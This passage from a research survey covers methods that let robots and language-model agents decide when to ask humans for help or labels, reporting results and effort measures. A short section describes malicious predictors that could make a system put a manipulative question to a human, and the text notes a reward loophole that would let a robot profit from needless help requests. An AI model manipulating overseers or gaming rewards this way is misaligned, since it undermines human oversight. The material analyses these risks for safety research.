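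The designer chooses a target rate of requests, such as 1% of steps. The program then sets the novelty and risk thresholds at the 99th percentile of each score in states the robot has visited, much as AIM does with its single score. Since either score can trigger a request, the total rate may be nearly twice the target. In simulation, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

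As in LazyDAgger, the conditions for returning control to the robot are stricter than those for handing it to the person, so the person takes over less often but for longer each time. The robot gets control back only when its action differs from the person's by less than the average difference in states the person has visited, and its risk is below the median.

In the main simulation, a robot arm learned to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Each method had 10,000 steps of training with a human supervisor. With HG-DAgger, the supervisor watches constantly and decides when to step in. The table leaves out the demonstrations that all the methods started with.

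| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Successes alone (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best robot, but its supervisor supplied 42% of the actions during training, compared with 10 to 17% for the other methods. Some of its lead may come from having more human data. By Hoque and colleagues' formula, ThriftyDAgger's total burden on the supervisor was lower than SafeDAgger's only if each switch counted for more than about ten actions. LazyDAgger's burden was lower than ThriftyDAgger's however much a switch counted. Both scores seemed to matter, since removing either one reduced the successes to 49.

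They also trained a surgical robot to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. It succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger. When it could call for help after training, it succeeded every time with either method.

Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots at once. When no robot needed help, they played a card memory game, except under HG-DAgger, where they had to keep watching the robots.

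| Method | Takeovers | Seconds in control | Card pairs found | Robot successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 533 | – | 5.1 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 448 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 415 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 365 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure here, but the robots still occupied people for well over half of a roughly 625-second session. Participants felt that the robots using SafeDAgger kept asking for help in nearly the same state. Newer methods, including AIM, have since outperformed ThriftyDAgger.

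### Asking when progress stalls

Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tie questions to the agent's progress instead of to the novelty or risk of a state. Their method, SPARQ, has both a price and a budget. The agent learns from the reward

r + λf − cq,

where r is the task's own reward, f is the human's feedback, λ is its weight, and q is 1 if the agent asked. It asks when its progress has fallen by more than a set amount, or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It must also have some budget left and must have waited long enough since its last question.

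They tested SPARQ on a simulated arm that learns to pick up a cube, with a program giving the answers.

| Rule | Success (%) | Budget used (%) | Return after query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61 | 0 | 91.1 |
| Ask at random | 100 | 12.6 | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100 | 13.2 | 192.4 |
| Always ask | 100 | 26.6 | 198.4 |

SPARQ matched constant asking with half as many questions, but random asking did too, with slightly fewer questions than SPARQ. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which the robot's only input is two numbers giving the cube's position. The experiment also hardly tests rationing. Constant asking used only about a quarter of the budget, so the limit never took effect, and the penalty of 0.05 per question was too small to matter against returns of nearly 200.

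SPARQ's rule resembles what people do. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervising simulated robots tended to step in when a robot's progress had slowed. But the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections, depending on the task.

SPARQ's other ingredient, a minimum gap between questions, predates it. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) tested one with twelve people, who copied words by hand while a robot learned to sort cups from a reward and from their approval or disapproval. The robot asked for attention only in states where no action had yet received more approval than disapproval. On average, people gave feedback on 3.0 of the robot's twelve actions and copied 136 words. When they had to decide for themselves when to check on the robot, they gave feedback on 5.8 actions and copied 77 words. Most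 of the benefit came from relieving people of that decision, since they gave feedback on 4.0 actions and copied 120 words when the robot asked at regular intervals. In simulations that continued from what the robot had learned, the three versions did about equally well.

### Learning when help is useful

A person's corrections are often no better than what the robot would have done, so it also matters whether the person is likely to get the robot out of trouble. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train a policy for requesting help that takes this into account. Their robot explores tunnels and other difficult places, and a person can help by marking a point for it to drive to. From records of 134 simulated missions, a network learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and after help. The same network learns when to ask through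 offline reinforcement learning, which uses only stored records.

The reward is 1 for a step in which the robot explores new ground and −1 for a step in which it doesn't. If a person answers a request and the explored area then grows by Δ, the reward is

1 + 10 / (1 + exp(−Δ)),

which is always more than 6. Help that leads to no progress earns −1. If nobody answers, the request earns −1 if the robot gets going by itself and 1 if it stays stuck. Nothing in this reward charges for the person's time when help is followed by progress, so in principle the robot could profit from asking for help it doesn't need.

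The learned policy asked for help less often than a stall rule, which asks when the robot has moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or found no new ground for 10 seconds. Jiang and colleagues first compared the two in 100 simulated missions. The learned policy explored 232 square metres with simulated experts and 217 with simulated novices, compared with 199 and 190 for the stall rule. It also explored at least two and a half times as much area per request. Fixed cut-offs on the same two predictions gave 219 square metres with experts and 205 with novices, so reinforcement learning improved on using the predictions alone. Jiang and colleagues also replayed 40 situations with and without help, and the robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

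The simulated operators answered immediately, unlike real ones. Jiang and colleagues modelled them on 27 people from an earlier experiment, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026). That experiment found that expertise affected when people stepped in and where they sent the robot, although the robot's situation mattered more.

Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a four-legged robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions. They also had to check the labels the robot gave to objects it detected.

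| | No requests | Stall rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to help and progress (%) | – | 47 | 63 |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy explored more with fewer requests, and people found the work less demanding, but they didn't trust the robot more or rate its requests as more useful. The policy evidently carried over to a real robot outdoors, though it had trained only in simulated, tunnel-like environments. But it was trained and tested only on exploration, so the results don't show how it would do on other tasks.

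Language-model agents can learn a similar judgement. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) describes training models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for useful questions and a penalty for useless ones. Models trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

### Getting help from another program

A robot can also spare the person by getting its help elsewhere. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, give the decision to a second agent that learns alongside the robot's policy. It repeatedly chooses one of three options:

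- Let the policy act.
- Steer the arm back towards a point on a successful demonstration.
- Run a program of set movements for the task, such as approaching an object and closing the gripper.

The second agent's reward is the task's reward minus penalties for calling either kind of help and for long turns. If help always succeeded, this agent might never learn that the policy had improved. The program therefore makes the policy act without help at intervals, and lengthens these periods each time the policy does well.

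Lin and colleagues trained a real robot arm on five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. The robot succeeded in 89.67% of attempts, and a person controlled it for 0.77% of the training steps. With HIL-SERL, in which a person makes the corrections, the robot succeeded in 83.67% of attempts, and the person controlled it for 54.03% of the steps. With AutoSERL, the automated method that had needed the least human control, it succeeded in 73.67% of attempts, and a person controlled it for 14.29% of the steps.

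The robot still needed about as much help overall as in HIL-SERL, with people and programs together controlling it for 56.04% of the steps, about the share the person alone controlled in HIL-SERL. Much of the saving depended on the program of set movements. Success fell to zero on both of the tasks where Lin and colleagues removed it. Learning which option to use added less. With fixed odds for the three options, the robot succeeded in 75% and 80% of attempts on those tasks, compared with 88.33% and 85% for the full method.

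The robot became more independent with practice. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% during training. A person still has to be ready to take over if the robot does something unsafe, which happened mostly early in training. The second agent can't choose this kind of takeover, and its reward includes no penalty for it.

### Choosing which samples to train on

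*E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also aims to reduce human work, but its program doesn't decide when to ask. A person watches the robot and takes over when they see fit. The program decides which of the recorded steps, the person's and the robot's, to train the policy on.

For each sample, the program estimates how much training on it would change the entropy of the policy's actions. Some samples would make the policy nearly certain too soon, so that it stopped exploring, while others would change almost nothing. The program ranks the samples in each batch by the size of this effect and ignores the lowest 5% and the highest 10%. Most of the ignored samples came from the person.

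Across ten tasks on real robots, Deng and colleagues report that success rose by 24.9% and human interventions fell by 9.3%. On the six tasks run on one of the arms, success rose from 66.7% to 84.2%, and the person's share of the steps fell from 59.4% to 50.0%. Ignoring the same number of samples at random didn't help as much on the one task where they tried it.

Selecting samples this way reduces human work indirectly, because a robot that learns faster needs fewer rescues. If the program ignores a correction, the time the person spent on it is lost. An agent could combine this kind of selection with any rule for asking, because it applies only after the samples have been collected.

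### What counts as human effort

These studies measure different costs, and each measure leaves something out.

| Method | What the study counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Active reinforcement learning | Observed rewards | How long each answer takes |
| ThriftyDAgger | Takeovers, actions, seconds, card pairs | Time lost in each switch |
| SPARQ | Questions | How long each answer takes |
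| Jiang and colleagues' policy | Requests, reported workload | Minutes spent watching the robot |
| UniIntervene++ | Share of steps under human control | Standing by, preparing the programs |
| E2HiL | Share of steps under human control | Watching between takeovers |

The choice of measure can change which method appears to take less of a person's time. In the ring-and-peg simulation, ThriftyDAgger needed a quarter as many takeovers as SafeDAgger but 2.7 times as many human actions. SPARQ's 13% is a share of the permitted questions and UniIntervene++'s 0.77% is a share of the robot's steps, so the two figures can't be compared.

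The share of steps under human control can also leave out most of the time a person spends. On UniIntervene++'s longest task, training took 131 minutes and the person was in control for 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. If somebody had to stay within reach of the controls for the whole session, it took over two hours of their time. HIL-SERL's figure also leaves out watching time, but much less of it, because the person was in control for over half of the steps.

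Comparisons between methods also depend on when human help is measured. In *ARMADA* (2025), the robots needed more human help at first than those using a rival method, Sirius. After two rounds of further training, the person's share of the work had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius.

When people supervise several robots, counting takeovers may leave out one person's work entirely. *HELP* (2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots. One controls robots remotely when they need help, while the other walks the floor, resets their workspaces and decides which robot needs a takeover. This division saves both people from switching between tasks, but a count of takeovers would include only the remote operator's work.

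When agents share a person, answering one delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) sets up this problem with language-model agents that choose suppliers, where a policy decides when each agent asks and which question the person answers. A script that always gives the right answer stands in for the person, so the experiment can't measure the strain of being interrupted. Hoque et al. and Kessler Faulkner et al. measured how much other work people got done between interruptions, but one team counted pairs of cards and the other counted copied words, so their results can't be compared.

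## Does choosing the questions help when language models are trained?

Filling a pool is much easier for a language model than for a kart. The state is usually a prompt, such as a maths problem or a request for advice, and the action is the whole response. Large collections of prompts already exist, and the model can write eight responses to each one without physical risk. A program can compare those responses before a person reads any of them. The responses change as the model learns, but a bad response to one prompt doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

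Human input is still slow to collect when language models are trained. A person may have to give the correct answer to a problem or say which of two responses they prefer, and either takes much longer than naming a steering angle.

### A model that marks its own work

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model trains on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to each problem, and each response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Somebody has to supply the correct answers, and *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train a model when the budget covers only some of them.

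TTRL, an existing method, trains a model without correct answers by treating the most common answer among the model's responses as correct. That answer is often right, so the model improves at first. But agreement among the responses doesn't show that an answer is correct, because the model can repeat the same mistake. Training then rewards the mistake, which makes it more common in later responses and more likely to be treated as correct again.

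Wang and colleagues saw this happen with models of several sizes. The voted labels became less and less accurate, and then the models' performance collapsed. Training remained stable when the program ignored every problem with a wrong voted label, so the wrong labels were probably the main cause. But ignoring those problems isn't a remedy, because it requires knowing all the correct answers.

### Which answers to buy

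The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response with the others to the same problem. A response with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the model has to work out how many games a player called Ted lost. Two of its eight responses give 3, two give 4, one gives 6, one gives 10 and two give no answer. The program breaks the tie in favour of 3, but the correct answer is 6.

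| Response | Number | Advantage with the voted label | Advantage with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.73 | −0.38 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.58 | 2.65 |
| Anything else | 5 | −0.58 | −0.38 |

The voted label would teach the model to answer 3 and avoid 6. Wang and colleagues measure the harm by the distance between the two sets of advantages,

CAG = √Σ (A_correct − A_voted)²,

where the sum runs over the eight responses. They call it the corrective advantage gap. It is 4.41 here, and it is zero whenever the vote is right.

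With eight responses, the CAG can't exceed 5.66. It reaches 5.66 if, for example, seven responses give the same wrong answer and the eighth is right, because the correct answer then reverses every advantage. An agent that chose problems by the entropy of the answers would probably skip this one, since the entropy is only 0.54 bits out of a possible 3. If all eight responses give the same wrong answer, the CAG is zero. The rewards are all equal whichever label the program uses, so GRPO learns nothing from the problem, and asking for the correct answer wouldn't help.

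Like action discrepancy, the CAG depends on the answer the agent is deciding whether to request. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, therefore predicts it, using two small classifiers. Their inputs include the spread of the answers, the lengths of the responses and the language model's internal activations. For each batch of problems, CARE works like this:

1. The first classifier estimates how likely each voted label is to be right. The most reliable 25% of problems (10% for the smallest model) keep their voted labels, which count for less in training the less reliable they seem.
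2. For the remaining problems, the second classifier predicts how many of the outvoted responses are right, which is enough to calculate an expected CAG.
3. The program buys the correct answers to the problems with the highest expected CAG, until it reaches the budget.
4. It discards the rest.

With a budget of 20%, a batch of 64 problems would have 16 voted labels, about 13 bought answers and 35 discarded problems.

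The classifiers learn only from requested answers, so the first one, like SafeDAgger's estimator, gets no direct correction when it wrongly trusts a vote.

### The results at each budget

The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on six sets of maths problems. The middle three columns are for a budget of 20%. In the random and entropy conditions, the program used voted labels for every problem whose answer it didn't request.

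| Model | Votes only | Random | Entropy | CARE | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.5 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 32.0 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 36.5 | 35.5 | 36.9 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 26.3 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

CARE gave most of the benefit of having every correct answer, while having the answers to a random 20% of problems gave almost no benefit over voting. The difference was even larger on logic puzzles, where the 4-billion-parameter model solved 85% with CARE, 30% with random choice and 90% with all the correct answers. CARE's total training time was only about 8% longer than with random choice.

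Much of CARE's lead, though, comes from discarding bad labels. The random and entropy conditions improved consistently when Wang and colleagues dropped the voted labels and trained the models only on the requested answers. Even choosing problems by their true CAG gave the 4-billion-parameter model only 35.0% on the maths problems, less than CARE, because the program kept the voted labels for the rest. The choice of problems also mattered, since CARE did worse when a random choice replaced its second classifier.

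Wang and colleagues tried larger budgets on the smallest model. With 40% of the correct answers, CARE matched training on all of them, and with 80% it did better.

The program in these experiments revealed answers already stored in a dataset of 17,398 problems instead of asking people. The results therefore show that fewer correct answers can be enough, but not how much human work this would save. The budget is a share of each batch, and training went through the dataset twice, so a 20% budget would require answers to 40% of the problems if the program chose different ones the second time. The model also tends to get the chosen problems wrong, and people may need longer than average to solve them.

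### Skipping comparisons the model can predict

An agent that learns from human preferences can use fewer labels by skipping the pairs whose outcome it can already predict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2025) presents two such algorithms, the theoretical APPO (active proximal policy optimization) and the practical ADPO.

APPO assumes that the reward of a response is a weighted sum of d known features and that only the weights are unknown. For each prompt, it works like this:

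1. Pick one response at random. Pair it with the response that has the highest reward on an optimistic estimate.
2. Compute the uncertainty u = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v), where v is the difference between the two responses' features and Σ adds up v·vᵀ for the pairs the human has already compared, plus a small constant.
3. If u is at most a threshold Γ, use the second response without asking.
4. Otherwise, draw a new second response from the current policy, ask the human which of the two is better, and update the estimate and the policy.

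The uncertainty u has the same form as VeSSAL's score, and it is low when earlier comparisons covered similar differences.

The number of questions is at most on the order of

d² / Δ²,

leaving out logarithms. Here Δ is a gap in reward, unlike in Kong and Yang's bound, where it described the person's reliability. It is the smallest difference, over all prompts, between the best response and any response that is worse than the best. If two responses are so close that people can't tell them apart, Ji and colleagues suggest treating both as best, so that they don't count towards Δ.

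The bound follows from two facts that Ji and colleagues prove. First, each answer reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs, so the sum of u² over all the questions is at most roughly d. Every question has a u above Γ, so there are at most about d/Γ² questions. Second, skipping a question loses at most about √d · Γ in reward. If Γ is slightly below Δ/√d, this loss is less than Δ. Any response that isn't the best loses at least Δ, so the chosen response must be the best one. Substituting Δ/√d for Γ in d/Γ² gives the bound of about d²/Δ² questions.

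The number of questions therefore stays bounded no matter how many prompts the agent sees. Halving Δ or doubling the number of features quadruples the bound. The designer has to know Δ in advance or find a good threshold by trial and error, which may itself require labels.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover ADPO, the version they tested on language models. It is based on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how far training has changed the probability of a response:

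r(x, y) = β · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y is the response, π_ref is the model before preference training and β is a constant. ADPO requests a label if

|r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)| ≤ γ.

If the difference is larger, the program uses the model's prediction as the label. On the larger dataset γ was 1.3, so under the Bradley–Terry model the program asked for a label whenever the predicted winner had at most a 79% chance of being preferred.

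The table compares ADPO with ordinary DPO, which uses every label. The benchmark column averages three tests, which cover science questions, common sense and resistance to popular falsehoods. GPT-4 models judged the responses for the last two columns.

| Starting model | Method | Labels | Benchmarks | MT-Bench (of 10) | AlpacaEval wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-Beta | DPO | 62,000 | 62.8 | 7.41 | 13.6 |
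| | ADPO without guesses | 34,000 | 62.9 | – | – |
| | ADPO | 16,000 | 65.9 | 7.20 | 12.7 |
| Zephyr-Gemma | DPO | 6,751 | 64.7 | 5.72 | 3.7 |
| | ADPO | 3,652 | 67.2 | 6.51 | 3.8 |

ADPO used 74% fewer labels than DPO on one model and 46% fewer on the other. Its benchmark averages were higher, mostly because of the test on popular falsehoods, but on Zephyr-Beta the judges rated its responses slightly lower than DPO's. With a stricter threshold, ADPO matched DPO on the benchmarks using fewer than 6,000 labels.

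It isn't clear how much of the saving came from choosing the questions well. DPO's own scores had almost stopped rising after 15,000 to 30,000 labels, depending on the benchmark, so a random half of the labels might have done as well as the 34,000 that ADPO chose when it didn't use guesses. Using guesses added three points to the average and more than halved the number of labels again. Only 76% of the guesses agreed with the stored labels, although the model had given each one a more than 79% chance of being right, so it was evidently somewhat overconfident. It trained on more than 10,000 wrong guesses, but they didn't cause a collapse like the one in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

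All the labels came from stored datasets. In UltraFeedback, the larger of the two, another language model had judged the responses, as Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) explain in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The 46,000 labels that Zephyr-Beta did not need would therefore have come from a model rather than from people. Ji and colleagues note that asking real people during training might be slower than collecting all the labels at once.

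### Asking about near-ties

ADPO asks about any pair the model rates as nearly equal, however many similar pairs people have already compared. If people really are evenly divided, it may keep asking, like the agent that keeps asking about the stone pillar. APPO would stop because its uncertainty falls with each answer, but its score doesn't account for how close the two responses are.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, combine the two criteria. They want a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair of a fixed pool. For each pair, the program estimates the margin m, the difference in reward between the two responses, and a confidence interval that extends a width w on either side of the estimate. If the interval doesn't contain zero, the winner is settled. The score is

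w − |m|,

which is how far the interval would have to shrink before it no longer contained zero. The table shows made-up values for three pairs.

| Pair | Estimated margin m | Width w | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If the agent asked about the widest interval, it would choose A, whose winner is already settled. If it asked about the smallest margin, it would choose B. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule chooses C, which has a fairly small margin and is still poorly understood.

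Their other algorithm uses experimental design to plan a whole round of questions at a time, working out in advance what share of the questions each pair should get. Ideally, the shares would minimize the largest value of w/|m|, so that close pairs get the narrowest intervals. The true margins are unknown, so the algorithm starts with rough estimates and a coarse target for precision. After each round, it drops the pairs whose estimated margins exceed the target, then halves the target.

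Zhao and Jun show how many answers this focus can save when pairs have nothing in common. Suppose that one of d pairs has a small margin ε and the others have a margin of 1. A rule based only on widths needs on the order of d/ε² answers, because it spreads questions almost equally across the pairs. The greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

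### Informative and noisy at once

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the noisiest answers are also the most informative about the reward weights. If p is the probability that the person prefers the first response, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.05 when p is 95%. The agent therefore learns little from an answer it can predict.

However, one answer about a near-tie gives very little information about which response is better. With a margin of 0.1, people prefer the better response 52.5% of the time, and it would take roughly 1,500 independent answers about that pair alone to be reasonably sure which is better. With a margin of 1, it would take about 14. Answers about similar pairs can reduce the number needed.

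Zhao and Jun include the noise in their model. The program treats each answer about a near-tie as weak evidence, can ask about the same pair again, and stops when the interval no longer contains zero. They assume that no pair is exactly tied, since the program could never settle it. The experimental-design algorithm also repeats all its questions at the end and fits the final reward model to the new answers, because its guarantee requires that the questions don't depend on the answers used in the fit.

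This covers random noise of the kind the Bradley–Terry model describes. But a person who sees no difference in quality might favour the longer response, and repeating the question wouldn't average that out. A person asked twice might also remember their first answer, so repeated questions would probably have to go to different people.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, which was labeled by people. The questions were chosen in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule's reward models were consistently more accurate than those of five alternatives, including random choice. Asking about the pairs with the smallest margins worked poorly at first but ended up nearly as accurate, while a rule based on overall uncertainty started well and then stopped improving. The dataset stores one answer per pair, so the program couldn't ask the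 same question again. The experiment shows that the rule can work despite real human disagreement, but it didn't test whether people take longer over close pairs or answer them less carefully.

The experimental-design algorithm was tested only on artificial data, with simulated answers about 100 pairs of responses. In 40 of the pairs, the better response would win only 51 or 52% of the time. After 20,000 answers, an average of 200 per pair, the algorithm had settled more pairs than any of the alternatives. Asking about the pairs with the smallest margins did worst, because it used most of its questions on the close pairs and left many easy ones unsettled. Few projects could collect 200 human answers per pair, and choosing the wrong response does little harm when the split is 51–49.

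### Close pairs or clear ones

Melikidze and colleagues do the opposite. For each prompt, they collect responses from 30 language models and pick a pair in which one response may be much better than the other. They reason that a clear contrast makes a good training example, even if its outcome is easy to predict. Models trained on these pairs did at least as well as models trained on earlier datasets, with as little as a sixth of the labels. *Active Reward Modeling* (2025) recommends pairs with moderate differences.

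The disagreement is partly about the goal. Zhao and Jun want the right winner in every pair, whereas Melikidze and colleagues mainly want a better language model. Different goals can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because the clear pairs also produced good reward models. Melikidze and colleagues used a large language model as the annotator, so their experiments don't measure human effort. People would probably judge clear pairs faster, which would be another reason to choose them.

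Neither approach is certain to beat random choice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that first picks uncertain prompts, then picks pairs of responses with a large difference in predicted reward, using reward models and GPT-5 models as the judges. The rule gave little or no improvement over random pairs, and each cycle of choosing and training took about 20 times as long.

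## What if the costly mistakes are rare and the agent does not doubt itself?

Random checks soon find common mistakes, but they hardly help if a model gets only one question in 100,000 wrong and that mistake does serious harm. Asking a human when the model is uncertain doesn't help either if the model is confident when it is wrong.

Christiano describes such a case in Arbital's *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*. A system predicts how a person would answer each of 100,000 questions a day, and the person has time to answer only one of them. The day goes well only if every prediction is acceptable.

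Suppose one of 100,000 daily predictions is bad, and each day the person answers a question about one chosen at random. The chance of picking the bad one is 1 in 100,000, so finding a single mistake takes 100,000 days on average, or about 274 years, and there is a bad prediction on every one of those days.

One answer may not fix the system, so Christiano's own count is higher. He compares the system's log loss, a penalty in bits for giving a low probability to the person's actual answer, with that of a predictor known to be good enough. On a bad day, the system's expected loss over all the questions is at least one bit higher than the good predictor's, so a random question adds at least 1/100,000 of a bit to the difference on average. He assumes that the system learns well enough to lose at most 10 bits more than the good predictor over all the questions it trains on. With random checks,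 there can therefore be up to 10 × 100,000, or a million, bad days.

Christiano wants a way to choose the question so that the number of bad days doesn't depend on the number of questions. He doubts that any method can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 (2¹⁰) bad days. In the worst case, there are about 1,000 equally likely models of the person, each makes one prediction that the others don't, and each answer rules out only one model.

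### Asking where the predictors disagree

The proposed way out is to keep several candidate predictors and ask about the questions on which they disagree. In the simplest case, the system has a list of n deterministic predictors. One of them is always right, but nobody knows which. For each question, the system does the following:

1. Collect the predictions of all the predictors still on the list.
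2. If they agree, give that answer.
3. If they disagree, ask the person, give the person's answer, and remove every predictor that got it wrong.

The person answers at most n − 1 questions, and the system never gives a wrong answer. The predictor that is always right stays on the list, so when all the remaining predictors agree, their answer is right. When they disagree, the person's answer eliminates at least one of them. The list starts with n predictors and always keeps at least one, so this can happen at most n − 1 times.

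With 1,000 predictors, the system asks the human about at most 999 questions, whether it handles 100,000 a day or a billion. It needs all 999 answers if each wrong predictor errs on only one question and no two err on the same one. If every disagreement splits the remaining predictors in half, ten answers are enough, as in the binary search for the steering threshold.

This version lets the system ask several questions in one day. With only one question a day, it may give bad answers. But if its predictions come from a predictor on the list, every bad day includes at least one disagreement, so asking about one disagreement each day limits the number of bad days to 999.

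Like binary search, the method can't survive a mistake by the person, because one wrong answer would remove the right predictor for good.

### Questions that are dangerous to ask

Searching for disagreements creates a new problem if some of the predictors are malicious. One of them could disagree on purpose about a strange question because asking the person that question would do harm. The question might, for example, contain text designed to manipulate whoever reads it.

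*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* refines Christiano's idea. The system answers each question before seeing the next. It asks the person only if the predictors that have scored well so far disagree significantly. When it asks, it gives the person's answer and updates every predictor's score. Otherwise, it gives the answer those predictors agree on.

A malicious predictor can still wait for a particular question to come up, but it can't make the system ask an arbitrary one. The scheme assumes that one predictor is good, that questions that arise naturally are safe to ask a person, and that the person is available whenever the predictors disagree. The hope is that the number of questions will be roughly proportional to the number of predictors, but the proposal doesn't prove this.

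Disagreements may also arise when the system can't stop and wait. The suggested remedy is to predict which questions are coming and ask about the contentious ones early. The search for these questions must not examine the predictors' internals or go through a huge number of possible questions, because a more powerful search could again find a question that a malicious predictor had designed.

### Knowing what it knows

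The elimination argument is a special case of a framework by Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses H, one of which is true. For each input, it must either make a prediction or output "I don't know". Two conditions must hold:

- Every prediction is within ε of the truth. A single worse prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must be at most δ.
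- The number of "I don't know" outputs stays below a fixed bound, ideally a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

After each "I don't know", the learner sees the right answer, possibly with noise. The guarantee holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs, so it also covers an agent whose actions change what it sees next.

An example from Li and colleagues shows how an agent can be wrong forever without noticing. The agent travels repeatedly through a small network of roads. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of three known features, but the weights are unknown. On its first trip, the agent takes the middle route, which costs 13. Ordinary regression finds weights that fit everything the agent has seen and predicts a cost of 14 for each of the other two routes. The agent therefore keeps taking the middle route, although the top one costs only 12.

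A learner that "knows what it knows" checks whether the costs it has seen determine the cost of a new road. A road with features (1, 1, 1) cost 3, and one with features (1, 0, 0) cost 1, so a road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2. But the top route includes a road with features (0, 0, 1), which no combination of those two roads gives. The agent can't work out that road's cost, so it tries the route and finds that the route is cheaper. With d features and no noise, it needs at most d such discoveries.

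Noise increases the number of answers the learner needs. When two predictors give probabilities instead of definite predictions, the learner has to add up their errors over many disagreements before it can drop one. For an accuracy of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, Li and colleagues' bound allows about 3,300 answers to tell two predictors apart, whereas one answer is enough if both are deterministic.

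### Why rich sets of hypotheses are a problem

The bound of |H| − 1 answers is small only if the set of hypotheses is small. A model with 100 on-off settings has about 10³⁰ versions. Some large sets, such as the weighted sums, have enough structure to need far fewer answers. But *reliable prediction*, an essay on the same problem, notes that this is hard to show for anything much richer than a short list or a linear predictor.

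Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give a simple set of hypotheses for which the framework works badly. Suppose the right answer is "no" to all but one of 100,000 questions, and the learner doesn't know which is the exception. If it always says "no", it makes one mistake and then knows the exception. If it may never make a mistake, it has to ask about every new question until it finds the exception, which can take 99,999 answers. This is no better than checking everything, and Christiano is worried about just this kind of case, where there is a single exception among ordinary answers.

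Allowing a few mistakes reduces the number of questions sharply. With at most k mistakes, Sayedi and colleagues' algorithm needs at most

(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

"I don't know" outputs. The table shows this for a million hypotheses, with the exact bound of |H| − 1 in the first row.

| Mistakes allowed | "I don't know" outputs, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |

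If the learner is allowed one mistake, it follows the majority of the hypotheses when fewer than 1,000 disagree, and otherwise asks. Each answer removes at least 1,000 hypotheses, so it can ask at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses remain, and the learner can find the correct one by elimination.

However, the learner in this model sees the right answer after every prediction, even when it didn't ask. An agent that gets answers only when it asks wouldn't find out about its mistake, much as SafeDAgger's estimator doesn't learn about the unsafe states it misses. The trade also doesn't help if the first mistake is disastrous.

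### Why the proof doesn't cover a trained network

Training a network produces one set of weights, not a list of the hypotheses that fit the data, so there are no hypotheses to compare or remove. An answer that would permanently eliminate a predictor from such a list may leave a network making the same mistake after retraining.

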